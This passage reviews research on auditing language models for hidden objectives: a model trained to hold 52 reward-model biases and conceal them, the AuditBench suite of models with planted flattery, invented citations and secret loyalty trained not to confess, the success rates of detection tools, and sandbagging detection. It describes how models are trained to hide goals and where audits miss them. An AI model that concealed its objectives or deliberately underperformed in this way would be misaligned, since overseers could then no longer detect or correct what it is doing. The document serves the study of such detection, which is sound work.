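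Researchers can also plant an objective in a model and ask investigators who don't know about it to find it. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025, in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. According to Kocher and colleagues, Marks's team trained a model to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, such as that recipes score higher with chocolate, even where it makes no sense. They then trained it to hide this. Not every team of investigators succeeded, even after tens of hours. Goel and colleagues point out that the teams had no access to the original model under the rules, so they couldn't compare it with the fine-tuned one.

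Other researchers later built an open copy of this model, using documents about the biases, demonstrations of the behaviour, and further training against disclosure. Kocher and colleagues compared the copy with the original and found words related to at least a third of the 52 biases. Several forms of "AI" ranked near the top of the list, along with "chocolate", "aluminum" and "Kotlin", a programming language. When they ran the models on Spanish or multilingual text, they also found names of colours, which match a bias about colour words in Spanish replies.

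Kocher and colleagues matched these words to biases using the full list. An investigator without the list would see "chocolate" and "Kotlin" and still have to work out what the model does with them, and why. The words would be good starting points for questions, which is how Kocher and colleagues recommend using them.

Shenoy and colleagues attached their adapter to the same copy and asked it 100 general questions. It described 16 of the 52 biases, compared with two without the adapter. But its answers never mentioned the objective that linked the biases, which was to score well with reward models.

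Researchers can't learn which methods work in general from a single planted objective. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore created 56 models covering 14 planted behaviours, including flattery, inventing citations and secret loyalty to a country. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that showed it or on documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one stronger than the other.

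An automated investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them was right. Its success depended on which extra tool it had:

| Tool | What it does | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion | Has the model continue many passages of plain text | 58.0% |
| User sampling | Has the model write many users' messages | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | Has the model finish many replies that someone else began | 51.6% |
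| None | The investigator only chats with the model | 35.5% |
| Automated audits | Provides transcripts from a general auditing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Changes activations to make replies more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools used only outputs, with another language model supplying a wide range of prompts. Tools that used activations helped on some models. They raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average when the model had learned the behaviour from documents and been trained with the weaker method not to confess, but they made almost no difference when it had learned the behaviour from conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence without improving the investigation, because the investigator ignored the evidence, lost it among irrelevant results or failed to draw the right conclusion from it.

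How the model was trained to have the behaviour mattered as much as the tool. Text completion succeeded over 80% of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from documents, but helped much less on those that had learned it from conversations. A model trained on descriptions of its own behaviour may repeat them when given a text to continue. Real training rarely includes documents that describe the resulting behaviour, so the lower figures are probably a better guide to how well such tools would find unplanned objectives.

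The investigator succeeded 59% of the time with an introspection adapter. Shenoy and colleagues compare this with 53% for the next-best tool, but *AuditBench* reports 58.0% for text completion, which would reduce the lead to one percentage point. Allowing ten guesses is also generous, because outside a benchmark nobody marks the guesses, and an investigator with one right answer among ten still has to find out which it is.

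In another game, investigators had to spot models that deliberately did badly on certain tests (*sandbagging*). Kocher and colleagues report that the auditing team classified only one of five models correctly. The adapter later made two sandbagging models report some kind of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of answers, compared with 15.8% for other misaligned models that weren't sandbagging. The higher rate is a useful warning sign, but the adapter didn't identify which abilities the models were hiding.

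### One goal or many habits

Most of these tests measure whether an investigator can identify what the researchers planted. The planted behaviour is part of the selection objective, because training rewarded it, but it may not be something the model pursues. A model can flatter its users or invent citations without any aim beyond the next sentence. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained their models to play a fictitious AI system and reminded them of the role during each audit, so a planted loyalty might belong to the character and disappear when the model stops playing it.

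The model with 52 biases is a better place to look for a pursued objective, because a single goal would explain all of them, although 52 separate habits would too. The adapter's output didn't mention a common goal, but that doesn't show which explanation is right. There may have been no such goal, or the adapter may have missed it. Shenoy and colleagues had trained the adapter on models with one behaviour each, so it may have learned to report what a model does rather than why.

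One of the 16 biases that the adapter reported is slight evidence for a common goal, because training had not instilled it directly and the model had generalised to it from the others. But habits can also spread to similar cases, so a stronger test would be to change the model's beliefs. Suppose researchers used documents to convince it that reward models now penalise chocolate in recipes and prefer cinnamon. The model should switch to cinnamon if it wants high scores, but keep adding chocolate if doing so is a habit.
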